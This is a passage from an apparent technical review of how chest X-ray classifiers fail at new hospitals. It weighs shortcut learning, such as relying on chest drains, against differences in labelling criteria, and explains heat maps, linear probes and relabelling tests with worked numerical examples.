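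heat at that position = max(0, Σ*ₖ* α*ₖ*A*ₖ*)

The map is coarse. A network that takes images of 320 × 320 pixels may end with grids of 10 × 10, so on an X-ray 35 cm wide each cell is 3.5 cm wide. A drain and the lung edge beside it can easily fall in the same cell. Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, so the map shows only evidence for a disease and cannot be used to explain why a network gave a low score.

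### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. A probe for drains is a logistic regression, like the last layer in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Researchers train it to predict from one layer's features whether an image shows a drain, without changing the network. If the probe does well on new images, that layer contains information about drains.

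The network may still not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of ways to inspect neural networks, notes that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers do not use. Suppose the last layer has one feature for the lung edge and one for the drain, with weights of 3 and 0 in the pneumothorax score. A probe could detect the drain perfectly, but the drain feature would have no effect on the score. Alain and Bengio's probes even worked on an untrained network, whose random layers cut the probes' error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

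A probe can also be accurate without detecting the property it was meant to detect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites highly accurate probes that had picked up the format of a task instead. A probe for drains might similarly detect signs of severe illness, which are more common in patients with drains.

One remedy is to measure how much the score changes when the layer's features move in the direction that the probe associates with drains. In the example above, the change would be zero. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this method and advises finding the direction from images of a single class, because otherwise the direction may reflect the disease as well as the drain.

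### Heat maps as warnings of error

Developers often show doctors a heat map beside each prediction, hoping the doctors will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heat maps reveal errors. They trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from NIH, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. Each network made 303,768 decisions across 12 findings.

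For each decision, the researchers measured how concentrated the heat was in the chest by dividing the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image. A chest that fills 60% of the image and holds 90% of the heat has a ratio of 1.5. They compared this ratio with a simple measure of confidence, the distance between the network's score and its threshold. The table gives the results for positive predictions by one of the networks, a DenseNet-121.

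| | NIH | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions that were correct | 36% | 53% | 43% |
| AUROC for separating correct from wrong: heat in the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| AUROC for separating correct from wrong: confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change in AUROC when heat is added to an error detector based on confidence | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Heat maps were nearly useless for finding errors at two of the three sites and less useful than the model's confidence at the third. At NIH, among equally confident predictions, those with more heat in the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the error detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right, so using heat maps made the detector worse. For the second network, a vision transformer, heat maps gave almost no improvement at any site.

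Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to a different mix of findings, since heat was nearly useless within individual findings at both sites. They also point to labeling errors, since some of the "false positives" at NIH were probably real disease that its text-mined labels had missed. If so, the heat maps for those predictions would look right because the model had found real disease.

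The measure can catch only some shortcuts. If a network relied on text in the corner of an X-ray, much of its heat should fall outside the chest. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's positive predictions had less heat in the chest than an even spread would give. But a chest drain lies mostly inside the chest, so the measure would miss a network that relied on drains.

Correcting a network's heat maps does not reliably correct its errors. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used experts' outlines to train networks to ignore everything outside the relevant region. They linked disease to the hospital or the X-ray angle in the medical images used for training, then changed that link in the test images. The method improved performance, but networks with better heat maps did not consistently perform better. In a simpler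 test with drawn crosses, one network generalised well although its heat maps still marked the misleading feature.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined". For example, a scanner that changes the contrast of the whole image leaves no particular region for a heat map to mark.

### Probing MedCLIP for drains and scanners

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and the text of medical reports. They attached 17 probes to its image encoder, one after each of 16 blocks of layers and one at the end. They trained the probes to predict pneumothorax or an enlarged heart, not drains. They compared the probes' confidence, measured as the average distance of their scores from 0.5, on X-rays with and without a drain.

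In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added artificial shortcuts to training images. Noise spread over the whole image affected confidence in early layers, while a local mark, such as a red square, affected it in later layers.

On NIH images, confidence stayed low until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for X-rays with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for those without one. Among X-rays without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that MedCLIP uses drains as a shortcut.

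The evidence for that is weak. A collapsed lung is also a local feature, so a network that recognised the disease itself would probably show a late rise in confidence too, and confidence did rise for pneumothoraces without a drain. Distance from 0.5 also doesn't show whether the prediction moved towards disease or away from it, so higher confidence on healthy patients with drains could mean more false alarms or more certainty that the lung is normal.

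The AUROC for pneumothorax suggests that drains mattered little. It was 0.840 among X-rays labelled as showing a drain and 0.812 among the others. A probe that detected only drains would have scored about 0.5 in both groups, because every image in a group has the same drain label. But this argument depends on accurate drain labels, and another network produced the labels for patients without a pneumothorax. The researchers looked at five images, and three showed a drain despite being labelled as having none.

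They also compared two makes of scanner in PadChest. For enlarged hearts, the confidence curves showed no sign of a shortcut. For pneumothorax, confidence rose early, as it would if the probes were using scanner noise. But only four of the positive test images came from one of the scanners, and that scanner's images also have a letter "R" on them, which could act as a local shortcut.

### A DenseNet and the upper right lung

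Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) used heat maps to explain one failure in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* They trained two networks on CheXpert images from Stanford and tested them on MIMIC-CXR images from Boston. The table gives the AUROC for pneumothorax, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.935 (0.872–0.989) | 0.810 (0.763–0.852) |
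| ResNet-50 | 0.914 (0.809–0.989) | 0.836 (0.795–0.875) |

The study was mainly about the networks' confidence. The researchers adjusted each network's scores to match how often it was right at Stanford, which made the scores more extreme. For the DenseNet, a pneumothorax score of 0.90 became 0.94. In Boston, the adjustment raised the DenseNet's average confidence in its wrong pneumothorax predictions from 0.79 to 0.82. The same happened with the other network and with the other finding, fluid around the lungs.

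To find out why the DenseNet did worse than the ResNet in Boston, the researchers looked at heat maps for its most confident predictions. In 15 of 18 correct detections of pneumothorax, the heat map mainly highlighted the upper right lung. All eight false alarms showed the same pattern. The ResNet's heat maps varied more, and it had only four confident false alarms. Zhang, Lam and colleagues suggest that many pneumothoraces at Stanford occurred when doctors inserted a catheter on the right side, and that the DenseNet had learned the location instead of the disease.

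The study did not vary the suspected shortcut or the labels, and a difference in labelling could produce the same heat maps. When a patient is upright, air in the chest rises, so a good detector should often find a pneumothorax in the upper lung. The researchers also trained the networks to treat Stanford's "uncertain" cases as positive. If Boston's radiologists left small or doubtful pneumothoraces out of their reports, the labelling program would have recorded those patients as negative. The DenseNet's correct detections in those patients would then count as false alarms, with the same heat maps as its other detections.

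A difference in labelling could even reverse the ranking of the two networks. Suppose that 1,000 X-rays include 40 large collapses, 20 small ones and 940 clear lungs. Network A gives every collapse the same high score, while network B detects only the large ones and scores the small ones like clear lungs. If small collapses count as positive, A has an AUROC of 1.00 and B has 0.83. If they count as negative, A has 0.99 and B has 1.00.

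The example also shows that a stricter criterion in Boston would barely lower the DenseNet's AUROC, because it would only add a few small collapses to a large number of negatives. For the AUROC to drop from 0.935 to 0.810, the network would have to score about 31 of Boston's 107 positive X-rays as healthy, by the earlier formula for label errors. Some probably were mislabeled in this way, because only the Stanford test images had labels from radiologists, but nobody has checked whether there were that many.

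The reversal may also be due to chance. The Stanford test had only 202 images, about seven of them with a pneumothorax, and the two networks' confidence intervals overlap at both hospitals.

The heat maps for the DenseNet's missed cases don't settle the question either. Grad-CAM normally removes evidence against a disease, so these maps cannot show what made the scores low. They marked the edges of the image, which the researchers took as a sign that the network used irrelevant features to rule out a pneumothorax.

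Recording which lung had collapsed would help show whether the network had learned to respond to the upper right lung or the labelling criteria differed. The first should cause more missed collapses on the left, while the second should affect both sides about equally. A radiologist could also reread the eight images that caused false alarms. The researchers fairly describe their heat maps as "qualitative, suggestive" evidence.

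### Searching for known shortcuts

SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis) automatically groups similar heat maps, so a researcher can inspect each group for signs of a shortcut instead of examining thousands of maps one by one. Delzer and Bender tested it on nine training sets in which they already knew the misleading feature.

In one set, made from the Camelyon17 tissue slides, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the tumour samples from another. The network trained on them classified only 55% of images correctly in a balanced test, and 9% in its worst group, so it clearly relied on the colour difference between the two hospitals' slides. Yet SpRAy could not separate the two hospitals' healthy samples, and instead grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some of them.

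SpRAy did better when the misleading feature was simple, such as background brightness in artificial images. On photographs of ovarian follicles, where the misleading feature was size, between 63% and 97% of the images in each group had the correct size label. In four of the nine sets, the researchers could not get labels good enough to use.

The test was difficult because, in most of the sets, only ten images in a class broke the pattern. Fully automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers sorted the heat maps by eye after trying many settings. They had the advantage of knowing the shortcut, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could get the same results. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a network has no shortcut. If SpRAy finds a suspicious group, researchers can test the feature by changing it in the images.

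### The right anatomy with a different label

Heat maps could still help with the 80 missed pneumothoraces in the invented example. None of those X-rays shows a drain, so a classifier that relied on drains should produce faint heat in no consistent place. A classifier that had learned the training hospital's 1 cm rule might instead produce weak heat along the edge of the lung and score the X-ray just below the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their DenseNet, where heat was more concentrated in the chest for missed findings than for correct negatives.

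A heat map that highlights the lung edge would be evidence against the drain explanation, but it would not show that the hospitals define pneumothorax differently. A classifier trained to detect every visible gap, but poor at detecting narrow ones, could produce the same map. A probe might show that the width of the gap can be read from the network's last layer. The developers could then probably adapt the classifier to the new hospital's rule without retraining all of it, but they would still need to know the rule, which neither the image nor the network contains.

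## How a relabelling test works and what it can rule out

In a relabelling test, readers relabel the new hospital's images using the training hospital's labelling rule, and researchers score the model's existing predictions against the new labels. The images and predictions stay the same, so any change in the score can only come from the labels. However, stricter labels can also raise the score of a model that relies on a shortcut, so a higher score does not prove that a difference in labelling caused the original failure.

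### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. The researchers fix the model, its threshold and the way they prepare the images, then save the model's score for every image in the external test.
2. They write down the training hospital's criterion, such as "count a pneumothorax only if the gap is wider than 1 cm".
3. Readers who cannot see the predictions or the original labels apply this criterion to every image.
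4. The researchers score the saved predictions against both the original labels and the new ones.

The readers have to label all the images, including those where the model's output matched the new hospital's label. If they looked only at the model's errors, any label they changed would raise its measured accuracy. For example, if a model matched the hospital's labels on 740 of 1,000 images, readers who tossed a coin for each of the other 260 would raise its accuracy from 74% to about 87%.

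Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, relabelled images to rescore people instead of a model. Fifty-one high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a classifier's help. One radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded all 50 images without seeing the original labels, the classifier's predictions, the students' answers or each other's grades. The researchers mixed in ten extra images, chosen to include more doubtful cases, so that the graders would use the whole five-grade scale instead of thinking in terms of yes or no.

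Readers can disagree even when they have a written criterion. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) used children's X-rays that a panel had labelled by the World Health Organization's definition of pneumonia for vaccine trials. Two readers sorted each of 4,172 images into categories such as pneumonia, other infiltrates and normal, and they disagreed on 2,358. Two arbitrators, who could not see the earlier readings, disagreed with each other on 1,214 of those. A relabelling test therefore needs at least two readers per image and a record of how often they agreed.

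### A worked example

If a difference in labelling caused the failure, the model should do about as well as it did at the training hospital once readers relabel the new hospital's images using the training hospital's criterion. If the model relies on chest drains, it should keep missing patients without a drain whichever criterion the readers apply, although its overall score may still rise.

Suppose a new hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, of which 600 are normal, 200 show a mild pneumothorax and 200 a severe one. The training hospital counted only severe cases as positive, while the new hospital counts mild ones too. Model 1 flags every severe case and nothing else. Model 2 flags every image with a chest drain. Drains appear in 120 of the severe cases, 20 of the mild ones and none of the normal images.

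| | New hospital's labels (400 positive) | Training hospital's criterion (200 positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: sensitivity | 50% | 100% |
| Model 1: specificity | 100% | 100% |
| Model 1: AUROC | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Model 2: sensitivity | 35% | 60% |
| Model 2: specificity | 100% | 97.5% |
| Model 2: AUROC | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Both models answer only yes or no, so the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

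Model 1's sensitivity doubles because the 200 mild cases it did not flag no longer count as misses. Model 2's sensitivity also rises, although it cannot recognise a collapsed lung. Its sensitivity is the share of positive patients who have a drain, which is higher among severe cases. An improvement after relabelling therefore does not rule out a shortcut.

Researchers can learn more from the size of the improvement by comparing it with the model's performance at the training hospital. Suppose 90% of severe cases there have a drain, so Model 2's sensitivity is 90%. Relabelling then narrows the gap in its sensitivity between the hospitals from 55 percentage points to 30, and closes Model 1's 50-point gap. But even a complete recovery is not proof, because if all 200 severe cases at the new hospital had a drain, relabelling would raise Model 2's sensitivity to 100% as well.

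### Crossing the labels with the drains

To tell the two models apart, researchers can combine relabelling with stratification, which means scoring patients with and without drains separately.

| Images | Number | Flagged by Model 1 | Flagged by Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, with a drain | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Severe, no drain | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Mild, with a drain | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Mild, no drain | 180 | 0 | 0 |
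| Normal, no drain | 600 | 0 | 0 |

Model 1 finds all 80 severe cases without a drain, and Model 2 finds none. The 20 mild cases with a drain matter too, because a model might flag any image that shows either a severe collapse or a drain. That model would also find all 80 severe cases, and only its false alarms on the 20 mild cases would reveal the shortcut. Twenty images are too few for a firm conclusion, because a model that flagged none of them might still flag up to about 14% of such patients in a much larger sample.

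Researchers who want a single figure can hold the share of drains constant. Under the new hospital's labels, 35% of positive patients have a drain. If researchers weight the severe cases so that 35% of them also have a drain, Model 1's sensitivity stays at 100%, but Model 2's returns to 35%.

Model 2's gain from relabelling depends on how strongly drain use is related to severity. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* cites evidence that doctors can safely observe a pneumothorax caused by injury without inserting a drain if it measures no more than 35 mm on CT. Where doctors follow that rule, drains should be more common among larger collapses. But at the Munich hospital where researchers tested CheXNet, drains were about equally common at every size. If 70 of the mild and 70 of the severe cases in the example had drains, Model 2's sensitivity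 would be 35% under both sets of labels. Researchers therefore have to count drains at each level of severity.

The Munich results also show that severity can be misleading on its own. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, CheXNet's AUROC for all patients ranged from 0.722 to 0.818 depending on the size of the collapse, and was highest for gaps wider than 2 cm. But at every size, CheXNet did little better than guessing when the only X-rays with drains were the negative ones, so the AUROCs for all patients aren't enough to show that it had learned a strict criterion.

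The most informative groups are often small. In the Munich test set that Rueckel and colleagues used, only 55 X-rays showed a single collapsed lung with a gap wider than 2 cm and no drain. If a hospital has no such images, grouping its X-rays by label and by whether a drain is present cannot distinguish the two models. The researchers would then have to edit the images or find X-rays taken before treatment.

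### Stricter labels can make the task easier

Relabelling can also raise the score of a model that uses no shortcut and learned the same definition the new hospital uses. Suppose both hospitals count every visible collapse, and Model 3 flags all 200 severe cases but only 100 of the 200 mild ones, because the rest are too faint. If readers relabel the images to count only severe cases, the model's sensitivity rises from 75% to 100% and its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.94.

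Model 3 and Model 1 differ in their false alarms. Under the stricter criterion, Model 3's 100 misses disappear, but the 100 mild cases it flagged become false alarms, so its accuracy is 90% under both sets of labels. Model 1 never flags a mild case, so it gains no false alarms. Researchers should therefore count the mild cases as negatives, because leaving them out would hide Model 3's false alarms.

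The commercial program in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* resembles Model 3. Researchers at the University of Tokyo Hospital tested it on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, with CT as the reference standard. It probably did not rely on drains, which were present in 45% of the collapses it found and 42% of those it missed. Its sensitivity was 61.0% overall and would rise to 97.4% if only collapses larger than 35 mm counted. But it also flagged 44.9% of the smaller collapses, so it had not learned to ignore them. It more likely missed the rest because small collapses are hard to see in this position. The program did worse in the lower part of the lung, where air tends to gather at the front or towards the middle of the chest and leaves only subtle signs on the X-ray.

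Medical statisticians call this variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease defined by a quantity, such as blood glucose, being above a cut-off. If a test measures the quantity slightly inaccurately, most of the people it misclassifies will be near the cut-off. When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity was 85% if values were spread continuously across the cut-off, and 98% if most healthy and diseased people were far from it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that some researchers prefer "effect" to "bias" because a result from a narrow group of patients is still valid for that group. Similarly, 97% is a fair estimate of how well the Tokyo program detects large collapses, but it is not evidence of which criterion was used to label its training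 data.

The spectrum effect can be large in medical images. Chen and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.993 for pneumonia on teaching images where more than two-thirds of 20 readers had agreed, and 0.845 on the rest of the images. The network and the definition of pneumonia were the same for both sets.

AUROC also depends on how researchers define positive and negative cases. *Factors That Could Impact on Liver Fibrosis Staging by Transient Elastography* describes a blood test for liver scarring whose AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 depending on the definition of "advanced" scarring. The AUROC was lowest when researchers compared only two neighbouring stages.

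A stricter criterion also lowers the prevalence, which affects accuracy directly. In the worked example, a program that never flagged anything would be right 60% of the time under the new hospital's labels and 80% under the stricter ones.

Baltay and colleagues' study shows a similar problem. Their readers judged 23 of the 50 knee X-rays too doubtful to count as positive or negative. Students working without the classifier were 78.4% accurate on the remaining 27, compared with 60.4% on all 50 under the original labels. But 21 of those 27 images were positive, so a student who always answered "positive" would have scored 77.8%. The classifier's benefit to the students also shrank, from 4.9 percentage points to 2.4, and was no longer statistically significant. Nor was it significant when the researchers counted all the doubtful images as negative, or all of them as positive. Reporting all three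 versions shows how much a result depends on the borderline cases.

### Whether the new labels follow the training criterion

The new readers can also see the drains, and a radiologist who notices one may infer that the collapse was severe and grade it higher. This mistake would favour Model 2, which uses drains as a shortcut. If the readers called all 20 mild cases with drains severe, Model 2's sensitivity would be 64% instead of 60%, and its specificity would return to 100%. Model 1's sensitivity would fall to 91%.

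Something similar may have affected the Munich labels. When a very small pneumothorax was in doubt, Rueckel and colleagues considered how plausible it was given the patient's history and earlier images. A history of treatment probably made a positive label more likely. The researchers also warn of the opposite error, because a patient with a drain may still have trapped air that the X-ray does not show. The drain is less likely to influence readers if they are asked to measure the gap in millimetres than if they are asked for an overall judgement.

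Readers may also apply a criterion more strictly or more leniently than the training hospital did. In the knee study, the new readers gave higher grades on average than the original ones (1.43 against 1.22). They moved five images from negative to clearly positive and none the other way. The original readers may have missed disease, but Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may simply have graded differently. The new readers did not agree well with each other either (kappa of 0.38 for positive against negative).

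Researchers often have no written criterion to copy. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray classifiers, the training labels came from Spanish radiology reports in PadChest, while radiologists labelled the external test images by looking at them. Nobody wrote down how large or how certain a finding had to be before a Spanish radiologist mentioned it. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating each prediction as defined by its training data, so that a network detects "NIH Pneumonia" rather than pneumonia. On that view, a criterion written afterwards is a guess about the training labels, and researchers need to test that guess.

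Readers can test the guess by measuring the gap in a sample of training images and finding the width above which most labels are positive. Sensitivity at the new hospital is a poor guide because it can stay high even if the cut-off is too strict. Suppose that 100 of the 200 severe cases have gaps wider than 2 cm and that the readers use 2 cm as the cut-off instead of the correct 1 cm. Model 1's sensitivity is still 100%, but it has 100 false alarms. Its accuracy is 80% under the new hospital's labels, 100% with the 1 cm cut-off and 90% with the 2 cm one. Researchers should still choose the cut-off from the training hospital's images, because a search at the new hospital would favour whichever cut-off best matched the model's predictions.

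### When relabelling does not improve the score

If the score does not recover, the labelling difference the researchers tested is less likely to be the cause, but the hospitals may still label cases differently in some other way. Suppose the training hospital labelled only air at the top of the lung as positive, and half of the mild cases and half of the severe ones at the new hospital have air there. A model that had learned this rule perfectly would find 200 of the 400 positive cases under the new hospital's labels and 100 of the 200 under a severe-only criterion. Its sensitivity would be 50% both times, although the difference in labelling accounts for every miss.

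The Munich study reports a result of this kind. Three senior radiologists rated their suspicion of each finding in the emergency department's X-rays from 0 (none) to 4 (certain). The researchers turned these ratings into four reference standards. The strictest counted only a 4 as positive, and the most lenient counted anything above 0. CheXNet's results for pneumothorax barely changed across the four, because the study's readers almost never chose a rating between 0 and 4. This makes it unlikely that CheXNet scored poorly because doubtful cases counted as positive. But a radiologist can be certain about a very small collapse, so the result does not rule out that the hospitals differed in how large a collapse had to be to count as positive.

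Inconsistent readers can also hide a real difference. If the readers in the worked example mistook a fifth of the severe cases for mild and a fifth of the mild ones for severe, Model 1's sensitivity would rise only from 50% to 80%. With a small test set and less consistent readers, the improvement might not be statistically significant.

If the model's performance does not recover after relabelling, that is not in itself evidence of a shortcut. A different scanner could make both mild and severe collapses harder to see, or the model could give lower scores at the new hospital, making its old threshold too high. To establish a shortcut, researchers need direct evidence that the model's output follows the artefact, such as different scores for patients with and without drains whose collapses are equally severe.

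### Controls

The most useful control is to have the same readers label images from both hospitals, ideally in one mixed set. If their labels for the training hospital's images match the original labels, the readers are probably applying the original criterion.

The readers should also mark the mild cases at both hospitals, to check whether the model flags them at each. A model that learned to count only severe cases will miss mild ones at both. If it flags mild cases at the training hospital but misses them at the new one, the cause is more likely to be a difference in the images. If relabelling raises the score by the same amount at both hospitals, the new labels have probably made the task easier without explaining the gap.

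As a second control, researchers can relabel a random 200 of the 400 positive images as negative, rescore the model and repeat this many times. Average sensitivity stays at 50% for Model 1 and 35% for Model 2, so having fewer positives does not explain why stricter labels raise it. But this control does not detect a shortcut. Stricter labels also raise Model 2's sensitivity above the random result, to 60%, because they remove mild cases, few of which have drains.

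Researchers should report AUROC as well as sensitivity. Suppose a model scores every severe case above every mild one, and every mild case above every normal image. With a threshold between mild and severe, its sensitivity rises from 50% to 100% after relabelling, just as Model 1's does. But its AUROC is 1.00 under both sets of labels, which shows that the new hospital only needs a lower threshold.

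They should also report the direction of the errors. A model trained under a stricter criterion than the new hospital's should mostly miss cases there, while one trained under a more lenient criterion should mostly raise false alarms.

CT can provide a reference standard that does not depend on how anyone read the X-ray. But CT also shows disease that is invisible on an X-ray, and counting this as positive makes a model look worse at reading X-rays than it is. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted an abnormality as positive only if CT confirmed it and radiologists also judged it visible on the X-ray. It cites an earlier study in which a program scored higher against a standard of this kind than against CT alone. Judging visibility brings back some of the subjectivity that CT was meant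 to remove, and Basar and colleagues did not measure how well their readers agreed.

CT also limits which patients researchers can study. All 940 patients in Basar and colleagues' study had a CT scan for medical reasons, so they were probably sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray. The time between the X-ray and the CT scan matters too, because a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can change within hours. Basar and colleagues allowed up to two days for pneumothorax, while the Tokyo researchers allowed six hours.

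Researchers still have to match a CT measurement to the training hospital's rule. One patient in the Tokyo study had a gap of 5 mm at the top of the lung and 4 mm at the side, but the largest pocket of air was 32 mm across on CT. Under a rule that counts gaps wider than 1 cm, this patient could be positive or negative, depending on where the radiologist measures and on which kind of image. To convert the rule, researchers would need patients from the training hospital who had both an X-ray and a CT scan.

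## What studies with changed labels have found

Many researchers have relabelled medical images or scored a model against a second set of labels, but few did so to explain a failure at a new hospital. Most wanted to check a dataset or choose a reference standard. Their results show how much labels for the same images can differ, and how much a model's score changes when only the labels change. Very few also looked for shortcuts.

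### Three sets of labels for the NIH images

Two groups have added new labels to images from the NIH collection, whose original labels came from text-mining. At Google, Majkowska and colleagues had three readers check a subset of the images for pneumothorax, fractures, nodules or masses, and airspace opacity (a white or hazy area in the lung). For the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, a competition for image classifiers, radiologists checked about 30,000 images for lung opacity, with one radiologist per image.

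Cohen and colleagues matched up the images and compared the labels using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (images positive in both sets) / (positives in one set + positives in the other)

F1 is 1 if two sets of labels are positive for exactly the same images and 0 if they have no positives in common. The F1 between the text-mined labels and the RSNA labels was 0.10 for pneumonia. The F1 between the Google and RSNA labels was 0.73 for opacity. Google's three readers also disagreed with each other on 10% of images for airspace opacity and 6% for nodules or masses.

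The low figure for pneumonia is probably due largely to differences in how the labels are defined. The text-mined label means a report mentioned pneumonia, while the RSNA label means a radiologist saw an opacity, which can have other causes. If the RSNA set had 19 times as many positives as the text-mined set, F1 would be 0.10 even if every text-mined positive was also an RSNA positive. In Cohen and colleagues' samples, 32% of the RSNA images and 0.5% of the NIH images were labeled as pneumonia, though the samples contained different images.

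This is good evidence that two labels with the same name can mean different things. But the people who built the datasets chose these rules, and the labels at two hospitals might differ much less.

Cohen and colleagues did not test whether the networks used shortcuts on the relabelled images. Networks trained on other hospitals' images detected pneumothorax well when scored against Google's labels, so they had probably not relied on features specific to their own hospital. They could still have relied on chest drains, which are common in the NIH images.

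### Changing only the labelling program

Cohen and colleagues also used both versions of MIMIC-CXR, one labelled by CheXpert's program and one by NegBio. Their labels rarely conflicted, mainly because most findings are absent from most X-rays, but the programs differed more in how many images they marked positive.

| Finding | Positive with CheXpert's program | Positive with NegBio | Difference |
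|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 972 | 696 | +40% |
| Enlarged heart | 3,743 | 3,275 | +14% |
| Pneumothorax | 560 | 500 | +12% |
| Pneumonia | 2,176 | 2,042 | +7% |
| Lung opacity | 5,426 | 5,301 | +2% |

When the two programs disagreed about a fracture, CheXpert's was almost always the one that marked it as positive. Cohen and colleagues looked at images on which the programs contradicted each other and found only one that NegBio alone had marked as positive. CheXpert's program was in effect applying a more lenient criterion to the same reports.

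The choice of labeling program may have affected one result. A network trained on NIH images seemed to detect enlarged hearts well on every dataset except the version of MIMIC-CXR with CheXpert labels. The other version of MIMIC-CXR, labeled by a different program, contains nearly the same images, so a new scanner or a missing shortcut cannot explain a difference in performance between the two.

A radiologist also checked the programs on a sample of reports. Agreement was lowest for enlarged cardiomediastinum (F1 of 0.46), the same label that stood out among the American veterans. Cohen and colleagues suggest that doctors are unsure how wide the heart must be, relative to the chest, before it matters.

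A network can use the same shortcuts in both versions, so comparing the versions cannot show whether it does. The comparison also cannot show how radiologists at another hospital would have written the reports.

### Labels from the image and labels from the report

People who read the same report can agree with each other and still disagree with someone who looks at the X-ray. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without seeing the images.

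The consultants agreed closely on the reports, with a kappa between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four most common findings. On the images, their kappa was 0.67 for fluid around the lungs but only 0.15 for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. For consolidation, they agreed almost perfectly on the reports (0.94), but the report labels agreed poorly with the image labels (0.22).

The direction of the difference between image labels and report labels depended on the finding. Of 165 images labelled positive for atelectasis, 123 had reports that were not positive for it. Of 148 reports positive for consolidation, 93 had images that were not. The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to missing clinical history. A reader who sees only the image may call a white patch an opacity, while a radiologist who knows the patient's history may call it consolidation.

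Fytas and colleagues then scored 21 published networks against both kinds of label. They also scored some of the networks after further training on Cambridge images. For lung opacity, the average AUROC was 0.77 with the image labels and 0.73 to 0.74 with the report labels. For consolidation, the averages were 0.77 and 0.71, respectively.

Most of these networks were trained on labels from reports, yet they did better when tested against labels from images, which is the reverse of what one might expect from concept shift. This is probably because radiologists use information that is not in the image when they write a report, and a network given only the image cannot reproduce that part of their judgement.

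These differences are small compared with the average drop of 0.25 between hospitals in Rafferty and Rajan's study. But several of the networks gave almost random scores for some findings, which makes the average difference smaller. Fytas and colleagues also left out uncertain labels, 248 from the image labels and 80 from the report labels, so the two scores do not cover exactly the same images.

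The choice of labels had a larger effect on which network looked best. The researchers compared the networks' rankings under the two sets of labels using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.96 for fluid around the lungs, but for atelectasis it was only about 0.21 among networks trained on images and text together and then trained further.

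Fytas and colleagues labelled the reports of 735 MIMIC-CXR images twice, once from the findings section and once from the radiologist's overall impression. Agreement between the two sets of labels had an average kappa of 0.31. Two hospitals' labels could therefore differ just because their labelling programs read different sections of the report. The researchers did not test any of the networks for shortcuts.

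### Childhood pneumonia and the WHO definition

A network can do better at a new site if the labels there are easier to match. Chen and colleagues trained a network on PERCH, a study of children with severe pneumonia in seven countries, and tested it on two sets of X-rays released by the World Health Organization (WHO). All the labels followed the WHO definition, which counts consolidation or fluid around the lungs as pneumonia. The network's AUROC was 0.928 on held-out PERCH images and 0.977 on the WHO images.

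Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to agreement among readers. The network had a higher AUROC on images that readers agreed on in both the WHO teaching set and PERCH. Readers agreed on about 79% of the WHO images.

| Test images | AUROC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| PERCH, readers or arbitrators agreed | 0.944 |
| PERCH, arbitrators disagreed | 0.859 |
| WHO teaching set, high agreement | 0.993 |
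| WHO teaching set, low agreement | 0.845 |
| Newer WHO set, all high agreement | 0.996 |

Reader agreement matters, but it may not explain the whole rise. The newer WHO set made up about half of the test images, and 176 of its 209 images came from PERCH. The network may have seen many of those PERCH images in training, which would raise its score regardless of how clear they were. On the older teaching set alone, its AUROC was 0.952.

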